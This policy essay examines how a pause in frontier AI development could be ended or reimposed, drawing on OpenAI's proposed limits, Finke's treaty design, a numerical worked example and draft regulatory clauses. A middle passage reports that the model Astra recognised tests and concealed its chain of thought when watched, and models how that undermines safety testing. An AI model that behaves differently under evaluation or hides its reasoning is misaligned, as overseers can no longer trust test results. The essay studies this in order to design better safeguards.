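OpenAI's proposal for common limits would apply the same idea to the whole industry. Nobody could pass the first limit until somebody had met certain requirements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the example of developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. A new monitor would be a protective measure, and it could also produce hazard evidence by showing people what models are planning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

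The limits would rest on perplexity "and other measurements", and the other measurements matter a great deal. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

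Another weakness of any staged scheme is that its drafters can only list findings they have thought of. OpenAI expects new capabilities to appear when log-perplexity, its preferred form of the score, falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki admits that the company does not know what these capabilities will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A scheme therefore needs a general rule for unexpected findings as well as a list of expected ones.

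Reimposing a pause is harder than lifting one. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes several versions of a scheme in which developers stop work after a failed test. Depending on the version, the scheme relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or the law. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that agreements among competitors might break antitrust law, so the voluntary versions may also need a government's help.

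Companies' existing promises are also vague about what happens during a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta half marks for its commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has sufficient controls. Meta described four steps for such a pause, including updating its framework, but did not explain how it would withdraw a model already in use. The evaluators thought this probably reflected Meta's practice of releasing models openly. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once outsiders have downloaded it, even if a later finding calls for it, so a staged scheme should make open release its last step.

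### Finke's proposal

Finke considers an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. He wants the condition for raising the cap to be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the risks have fallen even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. It should also be verifiable, so that all parties can tell when someone has met it, and leave states enough sovereignty that they are willing to sign. A successful precedent in earlier treaties helps.

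Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether the danger has changed. A criterion such as "the risk of catastrophe is now acceptable" addresses the danger directly, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met. Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He grades seven types of condition.

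| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the cap is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
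| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness here means both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but Finke calls how to measure it an open problem, so a medium grade for verifiability seems too high. A record without incidents is easier to check, but it would come from models below the cap and would be weak evidence about more powerful ones. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause incidents on purpose.

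Finke also surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none states a condition under which it ends entirely, although by his own account any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could, after a minimum period, end it for everyone with two years' notice. The treaties mostly deal with what happens when one state wants to leave, and none ties its end to the danger itself. Several are meant to last for ever, so their drafters had no reason to include such a condition. The designers of a temporary AI pause therefore have little to copy.

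The closest model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer. Its parties first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone the conditions for lifting them. Under his proposal, the agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation drafts conditions that address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties must then accept these conditions. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

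A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories would have time to respond.

Under this proposal, the agreement can end on procedure alone, without new safety evidence, if the parties reject the organisation's draft. A government that wanted to resume could reject every draft and then refuse an extension. If the parties accept a draft, the agreement moves to a phase in which the cap depends on the new conditions, which could require evidence.

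Finke could remove this exit by keeping the cap in place until the parties agree, and states that feared being trapped could still withdraw on four months' notice. But a government that wanted a permanent pause could then reject every draft. American officials blocked federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation for thirteen years by not replacing an ethics board.

A better default would be fallback conditions, written at the start, that apply if the parties have reached no agreement after five years. These could be crude, such as a small increase in the cap for any developer that passes a specified outside test. Governments that found them too strict or too loose would have a reason to negotiate better ones.

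Finke does not grade the accuracy or verifiability of the type of condition he recommends, because both depend on what the parties specify later. This is honest, but states that adopted such a condition would sign without knowing what kind of exit they had agreed to.

### A worked example

Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, 100 of which would produce a model with a serious hazard. These numbers are invented. A regulator can require either a clean test result or approval by a review body.

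Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test detects 70 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones. The test would pass 30 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so 3.6 per cent of the models that passed would be dangerous. If it detected only 30 per cent of the dangerous models, it would pass 70 of them, and 8.0 per cent of the 880 models that passed would be dangerous.

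The review body stops 50 of the 100 dangerous projects and none of the 900 safe ones. Of the 950 projects that proceed, 50 are dangerous, or 5.3 per cent.

| Rule | Dangerous projects that proceed | Safe projects that proceed | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 900 | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Test that detects 70% | 30 | 810 | 30/840 = 3.6% |
| Test that detects 30% | 70 | 810 | 70/880 = 8.0% |
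| Review that stops half | 50 | 900 | 50/950 = 5.3% |
| Review, then the 70% test | 15 | 810 | 15/825 = 1.8% |

So the review leaves a smaller dangerous share among the projects that proceed than the poor test does, but a larger one than the good test. The review and the test would leave the same share if the test detected 55 per cent of hazards, since 45 of the 855 projects that proceeded would be dangerous, which is also 5.3 per cent. Requiring evidence without asking how good the test is may therefore produce a worse rule than relying on a competent committee. But if the committee stopped only a tenth of the dangerous projects, 90 of the 990 that proceeded would be dangerous, or 9.1 per cent, and even the poor test would do better.

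The choice of rule does not depend on the assumption that 10 per cent of projects are dangerous. If half were, the good test would still be better, because 25 per cent of the projects that passed it would be dangerous (150/600), compared with 33 per cent of those that passed the review (250/750). People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on which rule to use. They will still disagree about whether the remaining danger is acceptable, although hardly anyone should accept 25 per cent.

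Using both rules leaves 1.8 per cent, but only if the reviewers catch half of the hazards the test misses. Reviewers who mostly read the test results would tend to miss the same hazards.

The good test also fails 160 models, 90 of them safe. A developer whose model fails can truthfully say that the failure is more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of real danger, and will press the regulator to ignore it. But a model that fails has a 44 per cent chance of being dangerous (70/160), compared with 10 per cent before the test. The regulator therefore needs a rule for retesting that is agreed before any model fails.

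### How far the analogy holds

AI hazards change with each model, so the risk of a wrong clearance grows as more models are cleared. If 20 different models passed the good test in the example, and each had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing, the chance that at least one of them was dangerous would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.964^20). Recombinant DNA was more like AI in this respect than it seems, because scientists could put almost any gene into the same host, and the NIH graded experiments accordingly. AI permissions could likewise apply to one model, or to a narrow range of models, and expire when a developer goes beyond that range. Repeated testing would be expensive, but a developer that can pay for a new frontier model could presumably afford it.

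Another difference is that an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas *E. coli* cannot recognise a laboratory. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that people were testing it. When told that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of it. Rodriguez says that the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

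In the worked example, if dangerous models recognised the good test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, the test would detect 35 per cent of hazards instead of 70. The share of dangerous models among those that passed would rise from 3.6 to 7.4 per cent (65/875), which is worse than the review. Nobody knows whether models that recognise a test hide anything, so a regulator cannot assume that they don't.

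Regulators have dealt with deceptive test results before. The licensing board for TMI-1 reopened its hearing because operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. For AI, testers can measure how often a model recognises a test and give a clean result less weight if it does so often. They can also study what models did in ordinary use, where there were fewer signs of a test. Above some rate of recognition, a clean result should not count towards ending a pause, and resumption would have to depend on barriers that work even if the model misbehaves.

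Some safety research may also need the systems that a pause forbids, much as biologists in 1975 needed some of the experiments they had deferred. But a pause on more powerful models would still leave researchers with current ones, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). Some questions about more powerful models can't be answered with weaker ones, and for these the researchers writing in Mint suggest "scientific preserves" under international control. A preserve would be closer to the single secure laboratory that biologists could have used in 1975 than to a general resumption.

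Exemptions for research can also weaken a pause. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay it announced in November 2026, and UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for some of the lost time. He has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A study of how to make a model follow instructions, for example, could serve either safety or capability.

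AI developers often decide for themselves when a pause is over. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals such as AI developers rarely show the restraint that scientists showed at Asilomar. It cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

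Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei says the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This is a better exit criterion than a fixed date because poor results can prolong the delay. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress.

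Commercial pressure is a reason to take the decision to end a pause away from developers, but it does not mean that pauses cannot work in an industry. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had a great deal to gain from drilling in 2010, but they waited for permits because the law required it. The scientists at Asilomar also had an interest in the outcome. The historical analogy is weakest for voluntary pauses by competing companies, because none of the main cases closely resembles them.

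### Clauses for a drafter

The clauses below combine review with evidence. Their numbers are placeholders. To settle who decides, a drafter could write:

A developer may resume a halted activity only after the review body publishes a finding that the developer has met the conditions for resuming. No member of the body may work for a developer, hold its shares or take its money. If the body gives no answer, the halt continues.

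The last sentence prevents a developer from resuming work simply because the reviewers are slow. It also lets a government block the work by never appointing reviewers, so the law should name a court or agency that takes over if the review body has no members for six months. The body also needs the power to cut off access to computing, or developers will be able to ignore its refusals.

A clause on reimposing the pause should cover failures of protection as well as bad test results:

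The developer must stop immediately if monitoring or shutdown fails, or if a model attacks systems outside its task, recognises tests more often than permitted, or shows a dangerous capability that the risk assessment did not cover. Work may restart only after the review body issues a new finding.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September would have triggered this clause, because the automatic shutdown failed. The clause includes unforeseen capabilities because Pachocki expects some. Many alarms will be false, so the halt should at first cover only the model concerned and others trained the same way. The body should have to retest within a set time, perhaps 14 days.

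For research during the pause, the important point is that the developer should not classify its own work:

> Researchers may study existing models. They may also run experiments that the review body has listed in advance, on isolated systems and below a fixed amount of computing power. They must give the body all their results, including unfavourable ones.

The body could reserve the most dangerous experiments for one secure site. It should first list the ones that would answer the questions on which resumption depends. Otherwise, researchers may spend the pause on whatever interests them most.

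Some questions will still be open when limited work resumes, and each needs a deadline:

> Every permission must list the open safety questions and state who has to answer each one and by when. If a deadline passes without a published answer, the permission lapses. The body may extend a deadline once, by no more than six months, and must publish its reasons.

Sequoyah's licence also set deadlines, but the plant kept running after its deadline for hydrogen control passed, even though the permanent igniters were still only a proposal. A drafter should therefore set each deadline before the developer's next planned increase in scale, because a regulator will find it easier to refuse a larger training run than to shut down a model that customers already depend on.
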